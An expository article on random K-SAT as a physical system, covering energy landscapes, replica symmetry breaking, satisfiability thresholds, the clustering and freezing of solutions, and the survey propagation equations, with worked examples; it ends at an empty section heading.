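# Glassy energy landscapes in random K-SAT and neural networks

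## Random formulas as physical systems

Random K-satisfiability, or random K-SAT, is the problem of deciding whether a large set of randomly drawn logical constraints can all hold at once. Each constraint involves K variables, and each variable is either true or false. Computer scientists use the problem to test search algorithms. Physicists took an interest because the number of broken constraints behaves like the energy of a disordered magnet, and they already had methods for studying such magnets. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) traces how these methods were later applied in the theory of neural networks, where errors on the training examples take the place of broken constraints.

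### Clauses, formulas and factor graphs

A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause joins K literals with OR, so one true literal is enough to satisfy it. A K-SAT formula joins M clauses with AND, and it is satisfiable if at least one assignment of values to its N variables satisfies every clause. Hayes (1997), in *Can't Get No Satisfaction*, gives a small example with three clauses, three variables and K = 2:

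(p OR not q) AND (q OR r) AND (not r OR not p)

Three variables allow 2³ = 8 assignments. Two satisfy every clause, one with p and q true and r false, the other with p and q false and r true. Each of the other six violates one clause.

A factor graph represents a formula as a network with a circle for each variable, a square for each clause, and a line joining each clause to each variable it contains. In the example, every variable appears in two clauses and every clause contains two variables, so the graph is a ring of six nodes.

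To draw a random K-SAT formula, one picks K distinct variables for each of M clauses and negates each variable with probability 1/2. The ratio α = M/N is the clause density. In a large formula, the number of clauses containing a given variable follows a Poisson distribution with mean αK, which is 12.6 for K = 3 and α = 4.2. Short rings like the one above become rare. Zecchina and Perrupato note that the graph around a typical variable is a tree out to a distance that grows like log N. This structure lets physicists treat the branches as nearly independent in the calculations described later.

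For K = 2, an algorithm can solve any formula in time proportional to its length. For K ≥ 3, the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time in the worst case, and such an algorithm would also solve thousands of other hard problems. We can infer little about typical formulas from the worst case, so researchers use random formulas to study them.

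### Energy and temperature

To treat a formula as a physical system, replace each variable by a spin sᵢ, equal to +1 for true and −1 for false. The energy of a configuration s is the number of clauses it violates:

E(s) = Σₐ Πᵢ (1 + Jₐᵢ sᵢ)/2

The sum runs over clauses a and the product over the variables i in clause a. The sign Jₐᵢ is +1 if the variable is negated and −1 if it is not. Each factor equals 1 when its literal is false and 0 when it is true, so the product equals 1 only if every literal in the clause is false. Solutions are the configurations with energy zero. Zecchina and Perrupato include a factor of 2 in front, which doubles the energies.

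The Gibbs distribution at temperature T gives each configuration the probability

P(s) = e^(−E(s)/T) / Z, with Z = Σₛ e^(−E(s)/T)

The temperature T is a fictitious parameter that sets how heavily violated clauses count against a configuration. As T → ∞, all 2^N configurations become equally likely. As T → 0, the distribution becomes uniform over the lowest-energy configurations. These are the assignments that violate the fewest clauses, which are the solutions if the formula is satisfiable. In Hayes's example, Z = 2 + 6e^(−1/T), so the two solutions together have probability 25% at infinite temperature, 48% at T = 1 and 98% at T = 0.2.

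*Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning* (Montanari, 2026) gives the heuristic that, at most temperatures T, the Gibbs distribution of a large disordered system is roughly uniform over all configurations below an energy set by T. Lowering T then shifts the distribution to lower-energy parts of the landscape.

Even the three-variable landscape has barriers. The two solutions differ in every variable, and flipping any one variable in either solution breaks a clause, so a search that flips one variable at a time and never accepts an increase in energy cannot get from one to the other.

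### Frustration, overlap and replica symmetry breaking

Spin glasses are alloys in which magnetic atoms sit at random positions, so that some pairs of atoms lower their energy by pointing the same way and others by pointing in opposite ways. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick (SK) model of 1975 drops the geometry and lets every spin interact with every other:

E(s) = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ, summed over all pairs i < j

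The couplings Jᵢⱼ are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/N, and they stay fixed while the spins change. A positive coupling favours equal spins and a negative one favours opposite spins.

If three spins are joined by two positive couplings and one negative, at least one coupling is always violated, because satisfying the two positive couplings makes all three spins equal, which violates the negative one. Physicists call this frustration. In the SK model, it greatly raises the minimum energy. If a configuration could satisfy every pair, its energy would be about −0.40 N^(3/2), or −400 million for a million spins. The true minimum is about −0.763 N, or −763,000. Montanari quotes this constant, which comes from a formula that the physicist Giorgio Parisi proposed around 1980. Michel Talagrand first proved the positive-temperature version in 2006, and Antonio Auffinger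 and Wei-Kuo Chen later extended it to zero temperature. In K-SAT, the random negations produce the frustration, since without them setting every variable to true would satisfy any formula.

Three ideas from the theory of the SK model carry over to K-SAT. The overlap of two configurations s and s′ measures how similar they are:

q = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ s′ᵢ

It is 1 when two configurations are identical, 0 when they agree on half the spins, and −1 when they disagree on every spin, as Hayes's two solutions do.

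A pure state is, loosely, a valley of the landscape. At low temperature the Gibbs distribution of the SK model splits into many such valleys, and a system that starts in one does not wander into the others. The sum Z splits in the same way,

Z = Σᵧ e^(−N fᵧ/T)

where the free energy fᵧ of valley γ is lower if its configurations have low energy or if it contains many of them. The counterparts in a satisfiable formula are clusters of solutions.

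Replica symmetry breaking takes its name from a calculation. The typical behaviour of a disordered system depends on the average of log Z over the random couplings (written 𝔼 below), which is hard to compute directly. The replica method uses the identity

𝔼 log Z = lim (n → 0) of (1/n) log 𝔼 Zⁿ

When n is a whole number, Zⁿ describes n copies, or replicas, of the system with the same couplings. After the averaging, the result depends only on the overlaps Qₐᵦ between copies a and b. The simplest assumption, that Qₐᵦ = q for every pair because the copies are interchangeable, gives inconsistent results in the SK model at low temperature. Parisi's solution replaces the single number q with a function q(x) on the interval from 0 to 1, because two copies may settle in the same valley, in neighbouring valleys or in distant ones, so their overlap varies from pair to pair. The valleys also form something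 like a family tree, in that the two smallest of the three overlaps among any three valleys are equal. In one-step replica symmetry breaking, the tree has a single level and the overlap takes only two values, one within a valley and one between valleys.

### A first bound on the threshold

Adding a clause can only remove solutions, so the chance that a random formula is satisfiable falls as α rises. For K = 3 a short calculation shows that it must vanish by α ≈ 5.19. Fix one assignment. A random clause rules out one of the eight settings of its three variables, so the assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. The αN clauses are independent draws, so the assignment satisfies all of them with probability (7/8)^(αN). There are 2^N assignments, and the expected number of solutions is therefore

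2^N (7/8)^(αN) = exp{N [ln 2 − α ln(8/7)]}

The exponent turns negative above α = ln 2 / ln(8/7) ≈ 5.19. The probability that a solution exists cannot exceed the expected number of solutions, so above this density almost every large formula is unsatisfiable. The same argument gives a bound of −ln 2 / ln(1 − 2^(−K)) for general K, which is close to 2^K ln 2 when K is large.

Below α = 5.19 the expected number of solutions grows exponentially with N, but a typical formula may still have none, because a very small fraction of formulas can have enough solutions to keep the average high. Suppose some assignment satisfies the formula. Each clause then has one of seven equally likely patterns of true and false literals, and in three of the seven only one literal is true. A given variable therefore supplies the only true literal in 3α/7 clauses on average, and in none with probability e^(−3α/7),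 about 12% at α = 5. Flipping such a variable gives another solution, so a formula with one solution usually has exponentially many. Just below 5.19 the expected number barely grows, so satisfiable formulas must be exponentially rare there, and the true threshold must be lower.

Physicists call the expected number an annealed average. The annealed calculation averages Z and then takes the logarithm, while the replica method is a way to compute the average of log Z.

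### The search for hard formulas

Random formulas were at first considered easy to solve. In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) showed that they can be hard if the distribution and its parameters are chosen well. They used a Davis–Putnam-type solver, which sets a variable, simplifies the formula, immediately satisfies any clause reduced to one literal, and backtracks when a clause has no literals left. For random 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables, the number of recursive calls peaked near α = 4.3. The share of satisfiable formulas dropped from nearly all to nearly none around the same density.

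*Evidence for a Satisfiability Threshold for Random 3CNF Formulas* (Larrabee and Tsuji, 1992) tested whether a peak like this depends on the solver, using two algorithms of quite different design, 500 formulas at each density, and up to 170 variables. The peak stayed at densities between 4.2 and 4.5. With the second algorithm, running times ranged from under 10 seconds far from the peak to almost 45 minutes at it, and the peak time doubled with every ten extra variables. This is good evidence that the difficulty comes from the formulas rather than the solver. Results on random formulas do not carry over well to formulas from practice, however. A variant of the first algorithm took twice as long as the standard version on random formulas but was 1.5 to 40 times faster on a set of structured ones.

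Hayes explains the easy–hard–easy pattern in terms of dead ends. At low density, most formulas have many solutions, and the solver often reaches one with little or no backtracking. Near the threshold, many partial assignments extend almost to completion before they fail. At high density, contradictions appear after a few choices and cut off large parts of the search. These formulas are easy only by comparison, since the time needed to prove them unsatisfiable still grows exponentially with N, though at a slower rate as α increases.

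The steepening of the satisfiability curve with N was what looked most like physics. Kirkpatrick and Selman (1994), in *Critical behavior in the satisfiability of random Boolean expressions*, analysed it with finite-size scaling, a standard technique for locating phase transitions from small samples. Kirkpatrick, Gyorgyi and colleagues (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of k-Satisfaction*, give the details of experiments run jointly with Selman: a Davis–Putnam solver, 10,000 formulas per data point, and up to 100 variables for K = 3. They plotted the fraction of unsatisfiable formulas against

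y = N^(1/ν) (α − α_s)/α_s

and chose the threshold α_s and the exponent ν so that the curves for different N fell on top of one another. A large ν means that the transition sharpens slowly as N grows.

| K | First-moment bound | Measured threshold | Measured ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.41 | 1.0 | 2.6 ± 0.2 |
| 3 | 5.19 | 4.17 ± 0.03 | 1.5 ± 0.1 |
| 4 | 10.74 | 9.75 ± 0.05 | 1.25 ± 0.05 |
| 5 | 21.83 | 20.9 ± 0.1 | 1.10 ± 0.05 |
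| 6 | 44.01 | 43.2 ± 0.2 | 1.05 ± 0.05 |

The first-moment bound exceeds the satisfiability threshold by about 25% at K = 3 but by only 2% at K = 6. The fit also accounts for the position of the peak in small formulas. The fitted density at which half the formulas are satisfiable is 4.17 + 3.1 N^(−2/3), or about 4.4 for 50 variables and 4.3 for 100.

Later work contradicts both fitted values for K = 3. A hundred variables were enough to show a sharp transition, but too few to measure it accurately. The cavity method later put the threshold at about 4.267, which differs from 4.17 by three times the stated error, and a later theorem requires ν ≥ 2 for every K ≥ 3.

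### From 2-SAT to 3-SAT

A threshold alone does not make formulas hard, since random 2-SAT has one at α = 1 and 2-SAT is easy. To find out what changes between K = 2 and K = 3, Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues mixed clauses of both lengths in *Determining computational complexity from characteristic 'phase transitions'* (1999). A fraction p of the clauses in each formula had three literals, and the rest had two. They drew 10,000 to 40,000 formulas for each curve, with up to 10,000 variables at p = 0 and up to 250 at p = 1.

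Up to p ≈ 0.41, the three-literal clauses did not shift the threshold, which sits at α = 1/(1 − p), the same place as for the two-literal clauses alone. The growth of the search cost changed at about the same mixture. At the density where half the formulas were satisfiable, the median number of backtracks grew linearly with N for p = 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and exponentially for p = 0.6. The problem is NP-complete for every p above zero, so typical cost and worst-case cost differ at p = 0.2 and 0.4.

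Monasson and colleagues explained the change by the backbone, the set of variables that take the same value in every lowest-energy configuration. Below the threshold, almost all formulas are satisfiable, so the backbone must contain a vanishing fraction of the variables. If it contained more, one more random clause would have a real chance of contradicting it. At the threshold, this fraction starts to grow smoothly from zero in 2-SAT but jumps to about 0.4 in 3-SAT. A solver that sets a backbone variable wrongly early on may have to search an exponentially large set of assignments before correcting it. The account is plausible, but the evidence for the jump came from listing every assignment of 3-SAT formulas with at most 28 variables, and the evidence on search effort came from one type of solver at four values of p.

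Monasson and colleagues' calculation with unbroken replica symmetry correctly predicted a jump in 3-SAT. But it put the threshold at 4.60, while experiments gave 4.27, and the backbone at 94% of the variables, while experiments gave about 40%. They concluded that accurate values would require a theory with broken replica symmetry.

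## How the set of solutions breaks into clusters

The calculation that wrongly put the 3-SAT threshold at 4.60 treats the solutions of a formula as a single group. That description holds only at low density. As α grows, the set of solutions changes its structure several times before it becomes empty. Krzakala, Montanari and colleagues (2007), in *Gibbs states and the set of solutions of random constraint satisfaction problems*, located these changes with the cavity method, a non-rigorous calculation that relies on the tree-like structure of the factor graph. For K ≥ 4 they predict four regimes:

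- Below the clustering threshold α_d, almost all solutions lie in one region.
- Between α_d and the condensation threshold α_cond, almost all solutions lie in exponentially many clusters, each with an exponentially small share of the total.
- Between α_cond and the satisfiability threshold α_s, a few large clusters hold most of the solutions.
- Above α_s there are no solutions.

A cluster in this sense is a set of solutions with exponentially fewer solutions just outside it, within a small fraction of N flips, than inside it. A process that samples solutions by changing a few variables at a time therefore takes exponentially long to leave the cluster. At some density above α_d, variables also start to freeze, meaning they take the same value in every solution of a cluster.

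### Counting clusters by size

Clusters differ in size by exponential factors, so the theory counts them size by size. A cluster with e^(Ns) solutions has internal entropy s. The complexity Σ(s) is the growth rate of the number of such clusters, so there are about e^(NΣ(s)) of them, and together they contain e^(N[Σ(s)+s]) solutions. When N is large, the sizes with the largest exponent outweigh all the others, and

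(1/N) ln(number of solutions) = max over s of [Σ(s) + s], subject to Σ(s) ≥ 0

The constraint matters because when Σ(s) is negative, the expected number of clusters of that size is exponentially small, so a typical formula has none.

In the simplest case, Σ(s) has a single peak, at the most common cluster size. The sum Σ(s) + s peaks at a larger value, s*, where the slope of Σ(s) is −1 and a small increase in cluster size exactly offsets the fall in the number of clusters. Most clusters are therefore smaller than the cluster that contains a typical solution.

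The clustering threshold α_d is the density at which a point of slope −1 first appears on the curve. Clusters can exist at lower densities, but they hold an exponentially small share of the solutions. Adding clauses eliminates clusters and lowers the curve, and condensation occurs when Σ(s*) reaches zero. Beyond that density, the constraint Σ ≥ 0 moves the maximum of s + Σ(s) to the right-hand end of the curve, where Σ = 0 and the slope is −m for some m between 0 and 1. The satisfiability threshold is the density at which the maximum of Σ(s) reaches zero and the last clusters vanish.

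### The random subcube model

In *Random subcubes as a toy model for constraint satisfaction problems*, Mora and Zdeborová (2007) constructed a model in which all three thresholds follow from short calculations. Its set of solutions is defined without clauses, as the union of 2^((1−α)N) random clusters. Within each cluster, each variable is independently frozen at 0 with probability p/2, frozen at 1 with probability p/2, and free with probability 1 − p. The cluster is the subcube of the N-dimensional cube {0,1}^N that contains every configuration matching the frozen values. Here α stands in for the clause density and p for K. With base-2 logarithms, a cluster with sN free variables has 2^(sN) solutions and internal entropy s. The numbers below are for p = 0.7.

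**Satisfiability.** The number of clusters, 2^((1−α)N), grows with N for α < 1. For α > 1 it rounds down to zero, so α_s = 1.

**Clustering.** A given configuration belongs to a given cluster if every variable is either free or frozen at the right value. For each variable this has probability (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2, or 0.65. The expected number of clusters that contain the configuration is

2^((1−α)N) (1 − p/2)^N = 2^(N[log₂(2−p) − α])

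The exponent changes sign at α_d = log₂(2 − p) = log₂ 1.3 ≈ 0.379. Below this density, a typical configuration belongs to exponentially many clusters, so the clusters merge and fill almost the whole cube. Above it, almost no configuration belongs to a cluster, and almost every solution belongs to exactly one.

**Condensation.** The number of free variables in a cluster follows a binomial distribution with mean (1 − p)N, or 0.3N. The probability that a cluster has sN free variables is about 2^(−N D(s‖1−p)), where

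D(x‖y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y))

Multiplying this probability by the number of clusters gives the complexity:

Σ(s) = 1 − α − D(s‖1−p)

The derivative of Σ(s) + s vanishes when sp / [(1 − s)(1 − p)] = 2. The solution is s* = 2(1 − p)/(2 − p) = 0.6/1.3 ≈ 0.462. At this point D equals s* − log₂(2 − p), and therefore

Σ(s*) = p/(2 − p) + log₂(2 − p) − α

This reaches zero at α_cond = 0.7/1.3 + log₂ 1.3 ≈ 0.538 + 0.379 = 0.917.

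At α = 0.6, for instance, there are 2^(0.4N) clusters. The most common ones have 30% of their variables free and contain 2^(0.7N) solutions in total. There are far fewer clusters with 46% free, about 2^(0.317N), but together they contain 2^(0.779N) solutions. A random solution therefore almost certainly lies in a cluster with about 46% of its variables free, even though almost all clusters have about 30% free.

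At α = 0.95, the expected number of clusters with 46% of variables free is 2^(−0.033N), so a typical sample has none. Its largest clusters have about 42.5% free, where the slope of Σ is about −0.78. Clusters with one fewer free variable are half as large but 2^0.78 ≈ 1.72 times as numerous, so together they contain about 0.86 times as many solutions. Because these totals shrink geometrically, a fixed number of the largest clusters can cover 99% of the solutions, however large N is. The expected number of solutions, 2^(0.429N), is exponentially larger than the typical number, 2^(0.425N), because rare samples with unusually large clusters inflate the average, as rare formulas do in the first-moment bound for K-SAT.

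Condensation changes the overlap between two random solutions. Below α_cond, they almost always lie in different clusters and have overlap 0. Above it, they have a non-negligible probability of lying in the same cluster, and if they do, their overlap is the frozen fraction, about 0.575 at α = 0.95. The two possible overlaps, 0 and the frozen fraction, are the two values in one-step replica symmetry breaking.

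Clustering alone has no such effect, because exponentially many clusters are compatible with any small part of a solution. Mora and Zdeborová's formulas imply that if we reveal a random solution one variable at a time, the remaining variables look unbiased until the revealed fraction reaches (α_cond − α)/(α_cond − α_d), which is 59% at α = 0.6. After that, a few clusters account for most of the solutions that match the revealed values.

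Krzakala and colleagues describe the same contrast in K-SAT. Below α_cond, any fixed number of randomly chosen variables are nearly independent. Above α_d, however, knowing the values of all the variables beyond some distance from a given variable gives information about its value, no matter how large that distance is. Mathematicians call this property reconstruction, and it defines α_d without reference to clusters.

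The model also matches K-SAT quantitatively when K is large and α is close to α_s. With p = 1 − 2^(−(K+1)), its complexity function agrees with the cavity result to leading order, and a fraction of about 2^(−K) of the variables is free in a typical solution's cluster. The agreement does not extend down to the clustering threshold, which lies at a much lower density. K-SAT clusters are not subcubes in general, because their free variables constrain one another, sometimes strongly enough to produce separate clusters with no frozen variables.

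### Predicted values for K-SAT

*Clusters of solutions and replica symmetry breaking in random k-satisfiability* (Montanari, Ricci-Tersenghi and Semerjian, 2008) gives the full calculation and adds the density at which the clusters of typical solutions acquire frozen variables. It doesn't list this density for K = 3 or K = 5.

| Threshold | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 | K = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, α_d | 3.86 | 9.38 | 19.16 | 36.53 |
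| Typical clusters freeze | – | 9.88 | – | 39.87 |
| Condensation, α_cond | 3.86 | 9.547 | 20.80 | 43.08 |
| Satisfiability, α_s | 4.267 | 9.931 | 21.117 | 43.37 |

Earlier cavity calculations had put the clustering threshold for K = 4 at 8.297. They weighted all clusters equally regardless of size, so they found the density at which Σ(s) first has a maximum. Between 8.297 and 9.38, the clusters exist but hold a negligible share of the solutions. The dominant region also becomes uneven before α_d. According to *Solution space heterogeneity of the random K-satisfiability problem* (2010), it develops exponentially many communities, which are groups of solutions with many more single-flip links to each other than to other solutions. Random walks on the solutions of individual formulas stayed in such communities for a long time well below α_d, and took longer to escape as α rose.

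For K = 4, Σ(s*) is already positive when the dominant clusters appear at α = 9.38, and it declines to zero at α = 9.547. For K = 3, the long-range correlation that marks clustering grows continuously from zero, rather than jumping to a positive value as it does for K = 4. Σ(s*) also starts at zero, at α = 3.86, and becomes negative immediately afterwards. 3-SAT therefore has no range of densities where exponentially many clusters share the solutions, and a few large clusters dominate as soon as clustering begins.

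Montanari and colleagues trace the difference to the stability of the single-group description. In 3-SAT, the transition occurs at 3.86, where this description becomes unstable to small perturbations. In 4-SAT, it would become unstable only at about 10.2, above the satisfiability threshold, and the discontinuous transition occurs first. The detailed results for K = 3 are less certain than those for K = 4, because the one-step equations had only inconsistent solutions for some cluster sizes. This may mean that the clusters themselves divide further.

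As K grows, the regime with many clusters takes up most of the satisfiable range. It is 0.17 wide for K = 4 and 6.55 wide for K = 6. For large K, Krzakala and colleagues give

α_d ≈ (2^K/K)(ln K + ln ln K + 1)
α_cond ≈ 2^K ln 2 − (3/2) ln 2
α_s ≈ 2^K ln 2 − (1 + ln 2)/2

The condensed regime thus narrows to about 0.19 clauses per variable as K grows, while the ratio α_d/α_s keeps falling. Proofs support the general picture. For example, *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) describes a clustering theorem for K ≥ 8. However, the formula for α_d needs a correction. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Single-Variable Connectivity in Random k-SAT* that the constant is about 0.871 instead of 1 under the reconstruction definition.

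### Frozen in what?

Papers on random K-SAT variously use "frozen" for variables that cannot change within a typical cluster, within any cluster, or within the whole set of solutions. These conditions begin at different clause densities.

Hayes's three-variable formula shows that a variable can be frozen in a cluster without being frozen in the whole formula. Each of its two isolated solutions is a cluster in which all three variables are frozen, but every variable has a different value in the other solution. Adding the clause (p OR not r) eliminates one of the solutions and freezes all three variables in the whole formula. *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026) calls the two cases local and global freezing and illustrates them with three-literal clauses that each remove one corner of a cube.

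The variables frozen across all solutions of the formula form the backbone described in the previous section. Below α_s, the backbone can contain only a vanishing fraction of the variables. This limit doesn't apply to variables frozen within a single cluster, because the same variable can be frozen at opposite values in different clusters.

Semerjian (2007), in *On the freezing of variables in random constraint satisfaction problems*, studied freezing in typical clusters through rearrangements, the sets of flips that lead from one solution to another. Flipping a variable may violate some clauses, and repairing them means flipping more variables, which may violate others. If the first variable is unfrozen, a limited number of flips is enough to reach another solution. This number diverges as the density approaches the freezing point. Clusters can form at densities well below that point, as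 the table shows for K = 4 and K = 6, and Wang and colleagues have proved that a clustered but unfrozen range exists for large K. The dominant clusters freeze only after condensation in 4-SAT, but in 6-SAT they freeze while there are still exponentially many of them.

Even when typical clusters are frozen, an exponentially small fraction of solutions may lie in unfrozen clusters. Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues (2016), in *The large deviations of the whitening process in random constraint satisfaction problems*, call the freezing of typical clusters "rigidity" and use "freezing" only for the density at which the last unfrozen solutions vanish. For large K, rigidity sets in near (2^K/K) ln K, but they estimate that unfrozen solutions survive up to about 2^(K−1) ln 2, half the satisfiability threshold. They calculated this for a related problem, in which each constraint requires both values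 to appear among its K variables, and translated the result to K-SAT. These rare solutions matter for search because solvers have repeatedly returned unfrozen solutions, even at densities where most solutions are frozen.

A frozen K-SAT cluster still contains exponentially many solutions. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026) points out that at any fixed density, a positive fraction of the variables appear in no clause, so they are always free. In 3-SAT at α = 4.2, this fraction is e^(−12.6), or about three variables in a million.

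More of the thresholds coincide in K-XORSAT, where exclusive OR replaces OR and each constraint becomes a linear equation modulo 2. *The satisfiability threshold and solution space of random uniquely extendable constraint satisfaction* (2025) recounts that clustering and freezing share one threshold in this problem, and that condensation occurs at the satisfiability threshold. The linear structure makes all clusters the same size, so a few large clusters can't come to hold most of the solutions while many others remain. According to Montanari and colleagues, XORSAT helped obscure the fact that K-SAT solutions can cluster without freezing.

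### Listing every solution of small formulas

The predictions above describe the limit N → ∞ and rest on a non-rigorous method. In *Exhaustive enumeration unveils clustering and freezing in random 3-SAT*, Ardelius and Zdeborová (2008) compared these predictions with results from small formulas, for which they found every solution. They treated the solutions as nodes of a graph, linked any two that differ in a single variable, and took the connected components as clusters. This definition applies to any finite formula, unlike the border definition.

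They first compared the number of clusters with the cavity prediction. At each density they drew 999 random formulas, picked the one with the median number of solutions and counted its clusters, then repeated this 1,000 times. Using the median excluded rare formulas with too many solutions to handle. The average of ln(number of clusters)/N was close to the predicted total complexity, which is the maximum of Σ(s), especially near α_s. This is good evidence that the theory describes real clusters, even in formulas with no more than 100 variables. However, the prediction starts at α = 3.92, and the data showed no noticeable change at that density.

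A procedure called whitening tests for freezing. It starts from a solution and marks a variable with a star if every clause containing it either has a true literal from another variable or already contains a starred variable. It repeats this until no more variables qualify. The variables left without a star form the whitening core and are all frozen in the solution's cluster.

In the solution of Hayes's formula with p and q true and r false, each variable supplies the only true literal in one clause, so none can receive a star and the core contains all three. Without the third clause, (not r OR not p), whitening gives every variable a star. First r gets one, because it appears only in (q OR r), which q satisfies. Then q gets one, because p satisfies (p OR not q) and the other clause contains a star. Finally p gets one, because its only clause now contains a star.

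Two solutions that differ in one variable always have the same core, because whitening can start from that variable. All solutions in a cluster therefore have the same core. Some variables outside the core may also be frozen, and small formulas almost always have a few such variables. For this reason, Ardelius and Zdeborová counted a solution as frozen only if its core was not empty.

They then started from a formula with all possible clauses and removed clauses at random, one at a time. They recorded when the first solution appeared and when the first solution with an empty core appeared, and repeated this 20,000 times. Memory limited them to formulas with fewer than 50 million solutions, and hence to N ≤ 100. The probability that an unfrozen solution exists falls more steeply with α as N grows, and the curves for different N crossed at

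α = 4.254 ± 0.009

This estimate concerns the freezing of all clusters. Ardelius and Zdeborová cite an unpublished analysis in which typical clusters in 3-SAT stay unfrozen up to at least 4.25. If both figures are right, frozen solutions dominate only in the last 0.4% of the satisfiable range, and unfrozen solutions are absent only from the last 0.3%.

The gap between 4.254 and the satisfiability threshold of 4.267 is only 1.4 times the stated error. Ardelius and Zdeborová consider it borderline statistically significant and expect it to be real mainly because theory predicts it. The crossing point did not drift visibly with N, whereas the corresponding point for satisfiability drifts strongly. A hundred variables may therefore be enough to locate the transition, but they are too few to measure how fast it sharpens. The theorem that requires ν ≥ 2 for the satisfiability transition also applies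 to this one, and in XORSAT the true scaling appears only at around 10,000 variables.

Small formulas also cannot reproduce every kind of cluster in the theory. Two large groups of solutions may be joined by so few single-flip paths that a random walk would almost never cross from one group to the other. The enumeration merges these groups into one cluster, although the cavity method treats them as separate.

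## Counting clusters with the cavity method

Listing every solution is feasible only up to about a hundred variables. The cavity method estimates the number of clusters in much larger formulas without finding any of the clusters. It calculates how this number changes when a formula gains a variable or a clause, assuming that a very large formula looks statistically the same before and after. Mézard, Parisi and Zecchina announced the result for random 3-SAT in 2002. *The random K-satisfiability problem*, by Mézard and Zecchina, gives the full derivation.

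### Removing one clause

Deleting a clause from a random 3-SAT formula leaves a hole, called the "cavity". The shortest remaining path between any two of the clause's three variables typically has a length of order log N, because the factor graph is locally a tree. If the lowest-energy configurations form a single group, correlations decay over such distances, so the three variables are nearly independent once the clause is gone.

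This independence turns one minimisation over N variables into many small ones. In the version that Zecchina and Perrupato give, E(i→a, s) is the lowest number of violated clauses when clause a is absent and variable i has the value s. F(a→i, s) is the same quantity when a is the only clause that contains i. Up to constants that do not depend on s,

E(i→a, s) = Σ F(b→i, s), summed over the clauses b ≠ a that contain i

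F(a→i, s) = min [Eₐ + Σ E(j→a, sⱼ)], over the values of the other variables j in a

where Eₐ is 1 if clause a is violated and 0 otherwise.

Only the difference in F(a→i, s) between the two values of s matters. F(a→i, s) rises by 0 or 1 when i changes from the value that satisfies a to the value that does not. It rises by 1 only if using any other variable to satisfy a would violate at least one more clause elsewhere. Physicists then say that clause a sends variable i a warning that the energy will rise unless i takes the value that satisfies a.

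The two equations now reduce to a rule about warnings. A clause sends a warning to one of its variables if each of its other variables receives, from other clauses, more warnings in favour of the value that falsifies the clause than in favour of the value that satisfies it. Warning propagation applies this rule repeatedly to every edge of the factor graph. It is exact on a tree, where one sweep inward from the leaves settles every warning.

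For random 3-SAT, assuming a single group gives a closed pair of equations. Let w be the probability that an edge carries a warning, and p₀ the probability that the warnings for a variable's two values balance. Then w = [(1 − p₀)/2]², and p₀ is the probability that two independent Poisson numbers with mean 3αw/2 are equal. Below α = 4.667, the only solution is w = 0. Mézard and Zecchina found that the energy of the nonzero solution becomes positive only at 5.18, so this calculation places the threshold far above the observed 4.27. The earlier figure of 4.60 came from a different version of the single-group calculation.

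### When the warnings have several solutions

Hayes's formula, (p OR not q) AND (q OR r) AND (not r OR not p), shows how the single-group assumption can fail. Suppose the first clause sends p a warning to be true. The third clause then warns r to be false, so the second clause warns q to be true, and the first clause therefore warns p to be true again. These three warnings form a loop in which each causes the next, and they describe the solution with p and q true and r false.

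Warnings can also travel round the ring the other way, forcing q false, r true and p false, which is the other solution. Having no warnings anywhere satisfies the rule too, as does having both sets at once, although every variable then receives contradictory warnings. Warning propagation therefore has four fixed points on this formula, two of which correspond to its two clusters.

A tree has only one fixed point, but the loops in a large random formula, though long, allow many fixed points, each with a different set of warnings. Mézard and Zecchina kept the independence assumption within each cluster but dropped the assumption that there is only one cluster. They asked in what fraction of the clusters an edge carries a warning, rather than whether it carries one.

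### The survey propagation equations

Pick a cluster of solutions at random, giving every cluster the same weight. For a variable j in clause a, let the survey u(j→a) be the probability that the other clauses force j's literal in a to be false. Clause a sends a warning to i if all its other literals are forced false. If these events are independent, the probability of a warning is

w(a→i) = Π u(j→a), over the variables j ≠ i in a

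To compute u(j→a), sort the other clauses that contain j into those with the same literal as a and those with its negation. Let U be the probability that no clause in the "same literal" group sends a warning, and V the corresponding probability for the "negation" group:

U = Π [1 − w(b→j)] over clauses b with the same literal

V = Π [1 − w(b→j)] over clauses b with its negation

The literal is forced false if there is a warning against it and none for it, which has probability U(1 − V). It is forced true with probability (1 − U)V and free with probability UV. In the remaining case, with probability (1 − U)(1 − V), the warnings contradict each other. No cluster of solutions can contain a contradiction, so we discard this case and rescale the others:

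u(j→a) = U(1 − V)/z, with z = U + V − UV

These are the survey propagation equations. Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina point out in *Threshold Values of Random K-SAT from the Cavity Method* that the equations are exact whenever the incoming warnings are independent, as on a tree. It is a conjecture that they also describe the clusters of a random formula.

*The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction* (Achlioptas and Vorobyev, 2026) starts the recursion with every survey equal to 1/2. For K = 3, each clause then sends a warning with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Suppose that two of the other clauses contain the literal and one contains its negation. Then U = (3/4)² = 9/16, V = 3/4 and z = 57/64.

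| Outcome for the literal | Before discarding contradictions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forced false | 9/64 | 3/19 |
| Forced true | 21/64 | 7/19 |
| Free | 27/64 | 9/19 |
| Contradiction | 7/64 | – |

The literal is forced true more often than false because two clauses can force it true and only one can force it false. In the next round, a clause whose two other literals are each forced false with probability 3/19 sends a warning with probability 9/361, or about 2.5%, instead of 25%. Most variables near the threshold are more tightly constrained than this one. At α = 4.267, a literal appears in 6.4 clauses on average. With six clauses on each side, the first update gives probabilities of about 0.45 for forced true, 0.45 for forced false and 0.10 for free.

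On a single formula, physicists iterate the equations until the surveys settle, and a search algorithm can then use the surveys to decide which variables to set. To describe typical formulas, they use population dynamics, which keeps a large pool of numbers representing the distribution of surveys. Each step draws the numbers of clauses from a Poisson distribution with mean αK/2, draws the incoming surveys from the pool, computes a new survey, and uses it to replace a randomly chosen old one. For K = 3, every survey falls to zero when α is below 3.921, while above that value the pool settles into a distribution with positive surveys.

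### From surveys to the number of clusters

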